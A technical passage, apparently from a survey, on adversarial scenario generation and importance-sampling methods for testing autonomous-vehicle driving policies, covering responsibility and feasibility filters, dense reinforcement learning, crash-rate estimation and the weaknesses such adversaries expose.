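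In Corso and colleagues' example of such a crash, the car fails to stop because of sensor noise, which the adversary also controls. They consider the car clearly to blame. But if the rules use the true positions, the driving policy may have responded correctly to false readings and still be judged at fault. To test driving decisions alone, a tester would have to switch off the noise or apply the rules to the positions the sensors reported.

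Whether the car is at fault also depends on the braking and response time the tester assumes. If the tester assumes braking of 0.4 g instead of 0.7 g, the safe distance at the crosswalk rises from 9.1 to 16 m. A car that starts to brake 12 m away is then at fault, but at 0.7 g it would not be. Corso and colleagues chose a response time of zero because their simulated car reacts without delay. A response time of half a second would raise the safe distance to 15.7 m, so danger would begin earlier, but the car would be allowed to wait half a second before braking. If a pedestrian walked out and the crash followed within that half second, no step would count as improper.

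The same settings would be very lenient for one car following another. With no response time and equal braking limits, the safe distance at equal speeds is zero, so the rear car could drive bumper to bumper without breaking the rule. Corso and colleagues warn that industrial users should choose the parameters carefully because they affect which failures the search finds. The threshold f_crit needs similar care because if the scene starts five seconds earlier, the same mistake makes up a smaller share of the run and may fall below the threshold.

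### Whether any escape exists

A car can break a rule before a crash that was unavoidable anyway, and it can obey every rule in a crash that it could have dodged. Feasibility methods leave the rules aside and ask whether some manoeuvre would have prevented the collision. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, use the *largest feasible region*, the set of states from which at least one driving policy keeps the ego vehicle clear of all other vehicles. They define it through

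V(s) = min over policies of [ max over time of h(s_t) ],

where h is −1 while the nearest vehicle is farther away than a set threshold and a large positive number once it is closer. The maximum picks out the worst moment of a run, and the minimum picks the policy with the least bad worst moment. If V(s) is zero or less, an escape exists from state s.

Nobody can try every policy, and runs with the tested policy alone would show only the ways to avoid a crash that this policy finds. Chen and colleagues therefore train a neural network on recorded runs with several driving policies. The training gives extra weight to actions that turned out safer than the network estimated, which pulls the estimate towards what a good driver could achieve. *SaFeR* uses the same technique with 300,000 recorded interactions and gives such actions four times the weight of others. A network trained this way has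 little basis for recognizing a way to avoid a crash that no car in the data attempted.

In FREA, the adversary gets a reward for reaching a point where it may come into conflict with the ego vehicle. It learns from this reward only when the ego vehicle is in the feasible region and stays there after the next step. Otherwise, training pushes it to restore the ego vehicle's escape route. Chen and colleagues compared this adversary with one without this limit and one that received a fixed penalty whenever the ego vehicle left the region. The table shows the results at intersections in two CARLA towns. The infeasible ratio measures how often the ego vehicle was in states that the network classified as having no escape.

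| Adversary | Town05: collisions | Town05: infeasible ratio | Town02: collisions | Town02: infeasible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 37.5% | 35.56% | 30.0% | 51.18% |
| Fixed penalty | 11.25% | 34.92% | 24.29% | 45.36% |
| FREA | 5.0% | 31.10% | 5.71% | 27.18% |

Switching the aim of training works better than a fixed penalty. But in Town05, FREA cut collisions by seven eighths and the infeasible ratio by only an eighth. If the ego vehicle had been unable to avoid a collision that often, it should have crashed in far more than 5 per cent of runs. Either the network classes too many states as infeasible, or many of these states lead only to a gap below the threshold rather than a collision. In both cases, the method may steer the adversary away from some fair tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the learned region changes with the training settings, which they attribute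 to limited data. They also report that the adversary tends to break traffic rules, since this criterion allows a car to run a red light as long as the ego vehicle can dodge it.

*SaFeR* applies the limit when the adversary chooses a move rather than during training. Twice a second, the program takes the 20 most probable of 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning, calculates a loss for each, and picks the one with the lowest loss. The loss is the resulting distance to the tested car if an escape remains, and V + 50 if none does. Suppose three moves would leave gaps of 4, 2 and 1 m, and the last, with V = 3, would remove every escape. The losses are 4, 2 and 53, so the adversary picks the move that leaves a 2 m gap. The paper warns that too cautious a limit produces scenes that are feasible but hardly challenging, and FREA's 5 per cent collision rate suggests this risk is real.

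### Replaying the crash with another driver

Whether a crash was avoidable is easier to check afterwards, when the adversary's path is known. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, replay the adversary's path and replace the tested policy with a model of a careful and competent driver. If the model avoids the collision, they attribute the crash to the tested policy. The "careful and competent driver" standard comes from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems. They use three such models: the Fuzzy Safety Model, which brakes harder as the danger grows; a Japanese model of a careful driver; and RSS.

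They applied this check to their own generator, CARS, and to three others on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city traffic. Two of these, STRIVE and SafeSim, are earlier generators that use learned traffic models, and the third is a simple rule-based interceptor. The table shows the share of crashes each reference driver avoided, and the share of time steps in which the adversary exceeded physical limits on acceleration, jerk or cornering.

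| Generator | Fuzzy Safety Model | Japanese model | RSS | Steps beyond physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.39% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.94% |
| Rule-based interceptor | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.08% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |

In this comparison, fewer than half of the crashes from each of the other generators revealed a fault in the tested policy, at least when judged by whether a driver who only brakes could have avoided them.

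Xiao and colleagues describe attribution as their generator's goal, but their published reward has no term for it. The adversary is rewarded for approaching the ego vehicle, closing in sideways and colliding, and penalised for taking time. The high share of avoidable crashes must therefore come mainly from other parts of the method. The generator chooses among several plausible courses of action at each point. When they restricted it to one, the share of crashes that were avoidable under the Fuzzy Safety Model fell from 88.7 to 45.2 per cent, and the share of steps beyond the physical limits rose to 27.4 per cent. An adversary that moves like a real car and approaches steadily seems to leave the ego vehicle more time to brake.

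Replay can make a crash look avoidable when it wasn't, because the reference driver, as with any replayed path, may escape simply through a difference in timing. It can also make an avoidable crash look unavoidable, because the Fuzzy Safety Model can only brake along the path the tested car took and so misses escapes by steering. This limit probably explains part of the drop to 57.5 per cent in a test with recordings from German roundabouts, where vehicles approach from the side.

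*From Attacks to Curricula* uses a more capable substitute driver because its goal is to train a driving policy. It calls a scene solvable if at least one policy can get through it safely. To test this, a rule-based expert that knows the other vehicles' future movements drives the scene from the start. The scene passes if the expert avoids a collision and completes enough of the route. The route requirement is needed because the expert could avoid many crashes by parking. The generator then learns from pairs of trajectories, one solvable and one not, using the same preference optimization as Nie and colleagues. If the expert fails against every candidate, the generator learns to prefer candidates that let the expert get further.

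The full method needed up to 40.6 per cent fewer training steps than a baseline, but it also selects scenes to match the policy's current ability, so the reduction isn't due to solvability alone. If the expert avoids the crash, an escape existed, but an expert that knows the future may brake for a car before that car has shown any sign of cutting in. If the expert fails, there may still have been an escape that it didn't find.

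*Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which generates scenes with language models, uses a test that needs much less computation. It calls a collision avoidable if, at any sampled instant in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 m of free space to the side or a clear distance ahead of more than v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres, which is 11.1 m at 11.2 m/s. Taken literally, the rule also counts a crash as avoidable when a pedestrian leaps out half a second before impact, because the road was clear a second earlier. The paper treats the result as weak evidence of a correctable fault.

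### The objection from defensive driving

Each of these filters depends on a view of what drivers owe one another. RSS separates acceptable, assertive driving from unacceptable, aggressive driving, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls this distinction fundamentally social because it depends on what a society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise present RSS as one interpretation of the duty of care. A tester who filters crashes with RSS therefore misses those that a different society, or a court, might blame on the car.

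Good drivers also avoid situations where their safety depends on everyone else behaving well. Suppose a pedestrian steps towards the lane when the car is 8 m away and travelling at 11.2 m/s. The car is already closer than its safe distance of 9.1 m, so the sideways gap is the last to become unsafe. The rules that Corso and colleagues use therefore require the car only to hold its line. It can continue at 11.2 m/s without acting improperly, although braking at 0.7 g would slow it to about 4 m/s by the time it reached the pedestrian.

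Feasibility filters can favour a reckless car. Chen and colleagues show that the region of states from which the ego vehicle cannot avoid a crash grows with its speed. Suppose a pedestrian can step out 12 m ahead of a car that has no room to swerve. At 11.2 m/s the car can stop in time, so the adversary may use this move. At 16 m/s the car would need 18.7 m to stop, so the same move counts as unfair. The faster car therefore gets an easier test, even though the test should expose its excessive speed.

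Several adversaries together can create the same problem. In *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), one vehicle causes the collision while up to two others reduce the ego vehicle's room to escape. A defensive driver might see the gap closing and drop back, but a check that begins in the last second before the crash would classify it as unavoidable.

RSS requires more than Corso and colleagues implemented, which partly answers the objection. Its five basic rules include taking care where visibility is limited and avoiding any accident that the car can avoid without causing another. The latter rule requires a car to brake or swerve even when someone else is at fault. But this duty begins only once the situation is dangerous, and it covers only manoeuvres that prevent the collision altogether. A car that could have hit the pedestrian more slowly, but could not have avoided the collision,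 is still not at fault under this rule.

Counting every crash, however, also holds the car responsible for everything that happens to it. Engineers then have reason to make it drive too defensively, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. Whether a crash counts as avoidable can depend on when the substitute driver takes over. If it takes over at the beginning of the scene and chooses its own speed, as the expert does in *From Attacks to Curricula*, it can arrive at the crosswalk at 11.2 m/s instead of 16, and the crash counts against the tested car, which was going 16. This works only if the substitute slows down before there is anything to brake for, which the Fuzzy Safety Model would not do because it brakes only in response to another vehicle.

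Testers can also compare several standards of avoidability. In Xiao and colleagues' results for city traffic, all three reference drivers avoided 73.8 per cent of the crashes and none of them avoided 2.2 per cent. Whether the remaining 24 per cent counted as avoidable depended on which reference driver was used. A tester who labels these crashes and keeps them can still check them for cars that were going too fast. An adversary may never produce these crashes if its reward excludes them.

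## Learning when crashes are rare

The adversary has fewer rewarded runs to learn from when only certain crashes earn a reward, or when the policy being tested drives better. Koren and colleagues compensated by adding a hint to the reward, based on the final distance between pedestrian and car, but such a hint can misdirect the search. Feng and colleagues kept the crash as the only source of reward and instead changed which time steps the network learns from, a method they call *dense deep reinforcement learning*.

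### Why the ordinary policy gradient fails

Most batches of runs contain few crashes or none. If a fraction p of runs ends in a crash, the variance of the gradient estimated from N runs, relative to the squared gradient, is roughly proportional to 1/(Np). When crashes become ten times rarer, the learner therefore needs ten times as many runs for the same precision. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) states that the variance grows exponentially with rarity, which agrees with this result if rarity means the number of zeros after the decimal point in p.

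Even a run that ends in a crash contains mostly irrelevant steps. A 400 m drive at 30 m/s lasts about 13 seconds, or 130 decisions if the adversary acts every 0.1 seconds. Suppose a car cuts in at step 90 and causes a crash. The basic policy gradient weights every action in the run by the same reward, so a car far behind that braked at step 12 gets as much credit as the car that cut in. This false credit cancels out over millions of crashes but not over a handful.

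Many modern learners also train a second network to estimate the value of each state, and use the change in value from one step to the next as a training signal. These estimates start out random and the reward is zero at almost every step, so early in training the signal is almost entirely differences between random numbers. Runs without a crash can therefore add noise even though they earn no reward.

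### Keeping only the steps that matter

Dense reinforcement learning edits each run before the network learns from it.

1. A program scores the *criticality* of every state, which is roughly the probability of a crash within a short time, such as one second.
2. It discards the uncritical states. A run with no critical state disappears from the training data altogether.
3. It reconnects the remaining states, so that each critical state leads directly to the next one.
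4. The network learns from the shortened runs, with the reward from the end of the run passing back through critical states only.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, write the criticality of a state s as

C(s) = Σᵤ P(u | s) · P(crash | s, u),

where P(u | s) is the probability of action u under the naturalistic model and P(crash | s, u) is the chance that a crash follows. For example, a car just ahead in the next lane might cut in during the next step with a probability of 0.001, and the cut-in might cause a crash with a probability of 0.3. If its other actions are harmless, the criticality is 0.0003. If the only other car is 100 m ahead, no action in the next second can cause a crash, so the criticality is zero and the program drops the state. The crash probabilities have to come from somewhere before the test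 begins, so testers calculate them with a surrogate policy, a stand-in for the tested one.

Reconnecting the critical steps helps the reward reach the decisive actions. Suppose steps 42 and 71 are critical and no step between them is. If the training signal fades by 5 per cent per step, only 23 per cent of it remains after the 29 steps back from 71 to 42. After reconnection the two steps are adjacent, so 95 per cent remains.

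Dropping steps might seem to bias the learning, but Feng and colleagues prove that it needn't. In the strict sense, a state is uncritical if the expected reward q is the same whatever the adversary does there. The average contribution of such a state to the policy gradient is

Σₐ π(a | s; θ) · q · ∇ log π(a | s; θ) = q · ∇ Σₐ π(a | s; θ) = q · ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. The state contributes noise and nothing else, so dropping it leaves the average gradient unchanged and can only reduce the variance. Wachi's split replay buffer, by contrast, changes the average because it shows the learner more failures than occurred.

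The proof also shows that if critical states make up a fraction ρ of all states, the variance falls to at most ρ times its former value. This bound assumes that a typical uncritical step adds as much noise as a critical one, which Feng and colleagues consider valid early in training, when the networks still give random outputs.

In practice, the criticality score replaces the strict definition. Flagging too many states keeps some useless data, but the average gradient stays correct. If the score misses a critical state, however, the learner is never trained on what to do there. For example, a score that looks one second ahead could miss a car that moves into position three seconds before the crash. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, report that existing predictors of criticality tend to be too cautious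 or to miss dangerous events. To address this, they train a predictor in stages, each on data with a higher share of dangerous events than the last.

### The corner-case experiment

In their demonstration, Feng and colleagues compared the dense learner with an ordinary one on 400 m of a simulated three-lane highway. The adversary controlled eight vehicles and received a reward of 20 per crash. Every 0.1 seconds, it chose a left or right lane change or one of 31 accelerations from −4 to 2 m/s² for each vehicle. With 33 actions per vehicle, there were 33⁸, or about 1.4 trillion, possible combinations per step.

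Both learners used *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a simpler relative of trust region policy optimization that removes the incentive to change an action's probability too much in one update. The dense learner discarded 80.5 per cent of runs completely and 99.3 per cent of all time steps. By the formula above, the variance of its gradient should fall to about 0.7 per cent of the ordinary learner's, the same reduction the ordinary learner would get from 143 times as much data. The dense learner's reward and crash rate rose during training, while the ordinary learner's reward never improved and its final policy didn't make crashes more frequent.

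The comparison may overstate the dense learner's advantage. Feng and colleagues collected 60,000 time steps for each training update in all their experiments, but the simulator passes only the critical steps to the dense learner. If all 60,000 were critical, the simulator had to run about 8.6 million steps to produce them, while an ordinary batch would contain only about 420 critical steps. Each of the dense learner's updates would then have required about 140 times as much simulated driving. A comparison at equal simulation time would show how much of the advantage comes from the choice of steps.

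### From finding crashes to counting them

For an estimate of how often the ego vehicle crashes in ordinary traffic, controlling eight vehicles at every step would be a handicap. The tester has to correct each crash by its importance weight, which is a product over all time steps:

W(x) = P(x) / q(x) = Πₖ P(u(k) | s(k)) / q(u(k) | s(k)).

Here u(k) stands for the actions of the background vehicles at step k, s(k) for the situation, P for the naturalistic model and q for the adversarial test. Each altered action multiplies the weight by another factor, so the variation compounds. Suppose each factor is 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability. The average weight is 1, as it should be, but the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per altered action. It is 1.12 after 3 actions and 164 after 130. With eight vehicles altered at every one of 130 steps, it is about 5 × 10¹⁷, which would make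 the estimate worthless.

Feng and colleagues therefore interfere as little as possible. At a critical moment, the criticality score identifies the most dangerous background vehicle and its adversarial manoeuvre. The neural network outputs the probability ε, between 0.001 and 0.999, that the vehicle carries out this manoeuvre. The vehicle's other actions share the remaining probability in their usual proportions, and all other vehicles follow the naturalistic model. Steps without interference contribute a factor of 1.

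Suppose a cut-in has an ordinary probability of 0.001 and the network sets ε to 0.2. The factor is 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005 if the car cuts in and 0.999 / 0.8, or about 1.25, if it doesn't. A run in which the car cuts in at the third such moment has a weight of 1.25² × 0.005, or about 0.008, so a crash in that run counts as less than a hundredth of a crash.

The network still has to learn when a high ε is worthwhile. The best adversary is the one that makes the estimate least erratic, so Feng and colleagues derive the reward from the variance of a single run's contribution,

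σ² = E_q[1(crash) · W_q²] − P(crash)².

The last term is the true crash rate squared, which the adversary cannot change, so it only has to reduce the first. If a separate policy b collects the training runs, that term becomes

E_b[1(crash) · W_q · W_b],

where W_b is the weight of the run under the collecting policy. Hence the reward is −W_q · W_b for a crash and 0 for any other run. The collecting policy uses the adversarial manoeuvre with a fixed probability of 0.01 at critical moments. Feng and colleagues also rescale the reward and cut it off at −100 and 100, so the match with the variance is not exact for extreme weights.

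### Why the adversary must not collect its own data

An *on-policy* learner trains on runs that its current policy produces. Feng and colleagues also trained an adversary this way. Tests with the finished adversary underestimated how often the ego vehicle crashes in ordinary traffic, even though the crash rate had risen during training.

For example, suppose a manoeuvre always causes a crash and has an ordinary probability of 0.01. An adversary that uses it in half of all runs gives each crash a weight of 0.02 and a reward of −0.02² = −0.0004. An adversary that uses it once in a thousand runs gives each crash a weight of 10 and a reward of −100. The first adversary is far better on average, with −0.0002 per run against −0.1. But in a batch of 200 runs, the second has an 82 per cent chance of causing no crash, and it then gets the best possible score, 0. Training can therefore favour an adversary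 because the batch contains none of the crashes it samples too rarely. Collecting the runs with a fixed policy prevents this.

Feng and colleagues prove that the best policy for collecting runs gives a run less probability the more often the current adversary already produces it, which is the opposite of what an on-policy learner does. It therefore mostly collects runs that the adversary rarely produces. Because this policy depends on the unknown optimum, they used the fixed policy instead. They report that probabilities of 0.05 and 0.1 would work as well as 0.01.

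### What the estimate achieved in simulation

On the two-lane highway, the crash rates in adversarial and ordinary traffic agree only if the average weight of a crash is

1.58 × 10⁻⁷ / 3.21 × 10⁻³ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁵.

Feng and colleagues simulated 3.15 million adversarial runs, which contained about 10,000 crashes. After weighting, these crashes add up to half a crash, the number expected from the same number of runs in ordinary traffic.

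Although crashes had become 20,000 times more frequent, the average number of runs needed for a 30 per cent margin fell only by a factor of about 2,100, from 1.9 × 10⁸ to 9.1 × 10⁴. In ordinary traffic, where every crash has the same weight, about 30 crashes are enough. With the adversary, about 290 are needed, because the weights vary and a few heavily weighted crashes dominate the sum. The 91,000 adversarial runs also don't include the simulation used to train the adversary.

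Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment on longer drives. The table shows the three-lane highway.

| Length of run | Runs discarded in training | Steps discarded in training | Runs needed, ordinary traffic | Runs needed, adversarial | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 91.73% | 99.70% | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 4.4 × 10⁴ | 2,300 |
| 2 km | 79.85% | 99.81% | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁴ | 1,500 |
| 4 km | 58.92% | 99.74% | 9.4 × 10⁶ | 4.5 × 10³ | 2,100 |
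| 25 km | 8.83% | 99.76% | 1.7 × 10⁶ | 1.8 × 10³ | 940 |

Almost every 25 km drive contains a critical moment, so the method can discard few whole runs, but the share of steps it discards hardly changes with run length. The method reduced testing less for the longest runs. The adversarial test took about 18,000 km with 400 m runs and 45,000 km with 25 km runs, probably because the adversary interferes more often on a long drive and each interference makes the weight more variable. In a simulated German roundabout with heavy traffic, the method needed 3,760 runs instead of 8.91 million. Feng and colleagues also used it with a real car on two test tracks.

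The adversarial estimate of the total crash rate agreed with the rate in ordinary traffic, but the 234 million ordinary runs produced only about 37 crashes, so that rate is known only to within about 27 per cent. Feng and colleagues also found agreement on the types and severity of crashes, but with so few crashes spread over several categories, the comparison could easily miss a large error in one of them.

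### Errors in the naturalistic model

Tsinghua University's *Accelerated crash tests for autonomous vehicles*, a feature on the 2023 study, says it is not yet clear how far national testing authorities will accept such results in place of road tests. An authority that accepted them would have to trust the naturalistic model, because the probabilities in the numerator of every weight come from it. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, every crash that begins with one cut-in should count double, and every crash that needs two should count four times. The margin of error doesn't include this, because it measures only random sampling error. If the tester has stored the situations and actions, they can easily correct the results by using a corrected model to recompute the weights for the old runs.

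Two later projects try to fit their simulations to real crash data. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator that uses accident data to set how often various adverse events occur, then uses dense reinforcement learning to adjust their frequency as the traffic develops. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, simulate crashes caused by human error. Each simulated driver has a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. A program then raises or lowers the probability of each kind of error, by at most a factor of two per round, until the mix of crash types resembles the real one.

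In the companion study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile in the simulated traffic and 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan crash records. Since they had tuned the model to crash statistics, the match mainly shows that the tuning worked. They had no real-world data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speed and waiting times at lights.

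They then tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban test site and estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, around a thousand times the human rate. The test gave the system the true positions of other vehicles, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by perception errors. The test also provides little evidence of how well the method works when crashes are rare, because at the estimated rate, some 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic without an adversary would produce the thirty crashes needed for a 30 per cent margin of error.

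This project's published formulas don't include a trained network. Liu and colleagues return to an earlier rule from the same research group, which calculates the probability of an adversarial manoeuvre directly from its criticality. Feng and colleagues had criticized that rule for its handcrafted shortcuts and its limits in space and time. Its reuse suggests that testers can sometimes skip the learning step, at least when the tested system crashes this often.

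### Crashes that the surrogate doesn't foresee

The weighting requires every possible crash to have a nonzero probability in the test. Feng and colleagues meet this condition in theory, because ε never reaches 0 or 1 and every ordinary action remains possible. But the test makes a crash more frequent only if the criticality score, which depends on a surrogate policy, reflects the danger.

Suppose the tested car has a fault that the surrogate lacks, and this fault alone causes a crash in one of every million ordinary runs. The true crash rate would then be about seven times the 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ that the test was designed to measure. The adversary doesn't provoke the fault, so these crashes occur at their ordinary rate, and a test of 91,000 runs has a 9 per cent chance of including one. In the other 91 per cent of tests, the estimate is too low by a factor of seven, yet its margin of error looks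 acceptable. If the crash does occur, its weight is close to 1, so this single run raises the estimate to about ten times the true rate.

Yang and colleagues raise this objection to the earlier, rule-based version of the method, and it applies to the trained one as well. Feng and colleagues' adversary did give an accurate estimate for a second vehicle model without retraining, but one success can't show that the surrogate covers every other car. Yang and colleagues propose using several surrogates, each with its own adversarial policy ψⱼ, and mixing them:

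ψ = Σⱼ αⱼ ψⱼ, where the αⱼ are not negative and add up to 1.

A mixture with equal shares covers more kinds of fault than any one surrogate but isn't tailored to any particular car, so the program adjusts the shares during the test. It uses a version of dense reinforcement learning, with a table instead of a neural network, to learn how likely the tested car is to crash after each action in each critical state. It then chooses the shares that bring the surrogates' combined prediction closest to what it has learned. It concentrates on actions where the car's crash probability differs most from the surrogates' prediction, relative to that prediction. If the surrogates predict a probability of 0.1 and the car's is 0.3, the gap is (0.3 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 2.

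In simulated overtaking manoeuvres, testing with several surrogates was more efficient than testing in ordinary traffic or with a single surrogate. However, the program learns only in states that are dangerous according to at least one surrogate. The table therefore misses any fault that the car shares with none of them, so the tester still has to guess in advance what kinds of mistake the car might make.

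Interfering with only one vehicle at a time also leaves crashes rare when they require unusual actions from two drivers. If each driver takes the required action once in a thousand times, both do so at the same moment once in a million. Raising one of the two probabilities to 0.2 still leaves the crash at one in 5,000. Feng and colleagues consider an extension to several vehicles straightforward, but each additional vehicle adds more factors to the weight. *RADE* (2025) criticizes the focus on single adversaries and instead uses a generative model of all road users together, with a risk level that the tester can raise to make crashes more frequent.

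*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* questions the policy gradient itself. It argues that earlier estimators of this kind, which improve the test distribution by policy gradient, have too much variance for long runs or large sets of actions. Feng and colleagues' 25 km drives show that long runs are possible, but there the network chooses a single number at a few critical moments. The alternative trains a network to imitate failures directly:

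- The program keeps a set of runs and proposes a new candidate for each one.
- It accepts a candidate with probability min(1, w′/w), where w′ is the importance weight of the candidate and w that of the current run. Both weights include a factor that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as a run approaches failure, so near misses can help at the start.
- It then adjusts the network to make the accepted runs more probable, and repeats the process.

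A failure that is likely in ordinary operation but rare under the network has a high weight, so the program almost always accepts it and the network learns to produce it more often. This helps keep the network from neglecting such failures, which was the problem with the on-policy adversary. In one example, a controller balances a pendulum that can fall to either side. The trained network pushes the pendulum further in whichever direction it is leaning, so it finds both kinds of failure. The method gave more accurate estimates than the methods it was compared with on four test systems. It still has to encounter a type of failure, or a near miss of that type, before the network can learn to produce it.

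*Flow to Rare Events* (2024) builds the test distribution with a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one while keeping its probabilities computable, so the weights can be calculated. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) addresses the margin of error with an estimator whose guarantees hold for a finite number of runs. The usual margin is based on the spread of the weights seen so far, which is too small if the crash with the largest weight hasn't happened yet.

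## What the adversaries learn to exploit

A crash helps engineers only if it reveals something they can fix. Most studies report how often their adversaries succeed but describe only a few crashes in detail, so nobody knows how common each kind of weakness is. These crashes reveal several kinds of weakness in driving policies, though some are caused by flaws in the test.

### Gaps in attention

In the crosswalk experiment by Koren and colleagues, the car does not react to pedestrians on the kerb. In the crash where the pedestrian starts 4 m from the centre of the lane, they walk towards the road at 1.4 m/s while the car keeps its speed of 11.2 m/s. The car reacts only when the pedestrian steps into the road, and then hits them.

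If the lane is 3.6 m wide, the pedestrian spends about 1.6 seconds outside it. A car that starts 35 m away covers half that distance in that time. To stop in the remaining 17.4 m, it has to brake at 3.6 m/s², twice as hard as if it had reacted at the start. Koren and colleagues suggest extending the car's sensing range beyond the kerb.

A policy can also receive the right information and use it poorly. *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020) puts the adversary in the car ahead of the ego vehicle on a straight highway. The adversary chooses an acceleration between −6 and 2 m/s² every 40 milliseconds. It can't change lanes or attack from behind, so in every collision the ego vehicle runs into the car in front. The adversary's reward at each step is 1 divided by the time headway (the gap between the cars divided by the ego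 vehicle's speed), capped at 100.

They tested two neural networks, both meant to keep a headway of 2 seconds. One had learned by imitation, from examples of driving, and the other by reinforcement learning. Against the imitation policy, the adversary developed different strategies in different training runs:

- In one run, it kept speeding up and slowing down until the ego vehicle came close while accelerating hard. It then braked as hard as it could.
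- In another, it slowed down until both cars were travelling slowly, then accelerated to top speed. When the ego vehicle came after it at high acceleration, it braked.

Kuutti and colleagues trace both crashes to one flaw. The imitation policy accelerates whenever the headway is above 2 seconds, even if the car in front is braking and the gap is closing fast. That alone shouldn't cause a crash. Suppose the headway drops to 2 seconds when the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and the car in front has slowed to 17 m/s. The gap is 60 m and the closing speed is 13 m/s, so braking at 1.4 m/s² would be enough to avoid a collision. The policy must also have braked too late or too gently once the headway fell below 2 seconds.

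The table shows the average results of five training runs, each with 2,500 simulated drives of up to five minutes.

| Speed range of the car in front | Imitation policy: collisions | Imitation policy: drives before the first collision | Reinforcement-learning policy: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s (as in the policies' training) | 486.6 | 563 | 0 |
| 12–30 m/s | 799.6 | 245 | 0 |
| 17–35 m/s | 315.2 | 1,031 | 1.2 |
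| 12–35 m/s | 644.0 | 579 | 2.0 |

Allowing lower speeds made the imitation policy crash more often. Allowing higher speeds seems to have made it crash less often, but mainly because the adversary took longer to cause the first crash. After the first crash, about 25 per cent of drives in the 17–30 m/s range ended in a crash, compared with 21 per cent in the 17–35 m/s range.

Both policies had earlier passed ten hours of manually designed tests without a collision, and the imitation policy had looked safer in those tests. Kuutti and colleagues conclude that the adversary is much better at finding weaknesses. But the amounts of testing were very different. In the 17–30 m/s range, the first collision came after 563 five-minute drives, or about 47 hours, so ten hours with an untrained adversary would probably have found nothing either.

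### Evasive reflexes

Some crashes happen because the ego vehicle avoids one danger and runs into another. Feng and colleagues describe an example from the demonstration in which their adversary controlled eight vehicles. A background vehicle cuts in front of the ego vehicle, which changes lanes to avoid it and hits a car already in the next lane. The policy chose the wrong response if braking would have prevented a collision with the vehicle that cut in, but otherwise it may have had no safe choice.

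The crash into a rock in Wachi's experiment is easier to blame on the tested policy. The adversary approaches without touching the ego vehicle or any obstacle, and the ego vehicle moves away and hits the rock. Because the avoidance rule responds to the nearest car, an adversary can make the ego vehicle leave its path by choosing where to approach. A possible fix is to check the escape path for obstacles before taking it.

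### Closed escape routes and delayed set-ups

In another crash from Feng and colleagues' demonstration, three vehicles surround the ego vehicle:

1. The car ahead in the right-hand lane cuts in front of it.
2. The car behind in the left-hand lane moves to the right.
3. The car behind in the right-hand lane accelerates.

The adversaries coordinate to leave the ego vehicle no escape route, and it crashes. Strangers would rarely coordinate like this, so if the crash reveals a weakness in the policy, it is that the policy didn't drop back while it still had room.

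The adversary also set up a crash in the demonstration well before it happened. The car ahead on the right cuts in and forces the ego vehicle to brake. The criticality score classes the next 2.8 seconds, or 28 time steps, as harmless. Then the car behind on the right changes lanes and collides with the ego vehicle. Braking lets that car catch up. If the ego vehicle ends up 5 m/s slower than the right-hand lane, a car that was 14 m behind draws level in 2.8 seconds. A policy that considers only the car in front may handle the cut-in correctly and still end up in a dangerous position. But on a real road, most people would blame the driver who changed lanes into an occupied space.

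### Sensor errors combined with movement

A false sensor reading can make a pedestrian's movement at the crosswalk more dangerous by making someone who has just stepped off the kerb appear to be still on it. With an error of 0.3 m, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s appears to be on the kerb for another 0.2 seconds, during which the car travels 2.4 m. The filter gives little protection because it moves its position estimate 85 per cent of the way towards each new reading.

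The adversaries trained by Koren and colleagues nevertheless relied mainly on the pedestrian's movement, and the reinforcement learner used hardly any sensor error. The reward probably explains this. If the pedestrian speeds up once, every later position changes, but a false reading has to be repeated at each step to keep its effect, and the reward penalizes each repetition.

### Situations unlike the training data

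A neural network may fail in situations that its training didn't cover. In the highway experiment, the policy trained by reinforcement learning crashed only when the car in front could go faster than 30 m/s, the top speed in training, and even then only 16 times in 25,000 drives. Some of these crashes may have been hard for any policy to avoid. An ego vehicle travelling at 35 m/s with a 2-second headway has to brake at 3.8 m/s² if the car in front has slowed to 12 m/s, and the most slippery road in the tests allows about 3.9 m/s².

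*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) separates unfamiliarity from physical difficulty more clearly. The researchers trained adversaries to beat simulated robots in two-player games. They chose games in which one player's gain is the other's loss because in driving, where road users have to cooperate, even the best possible policy may be exploitable.

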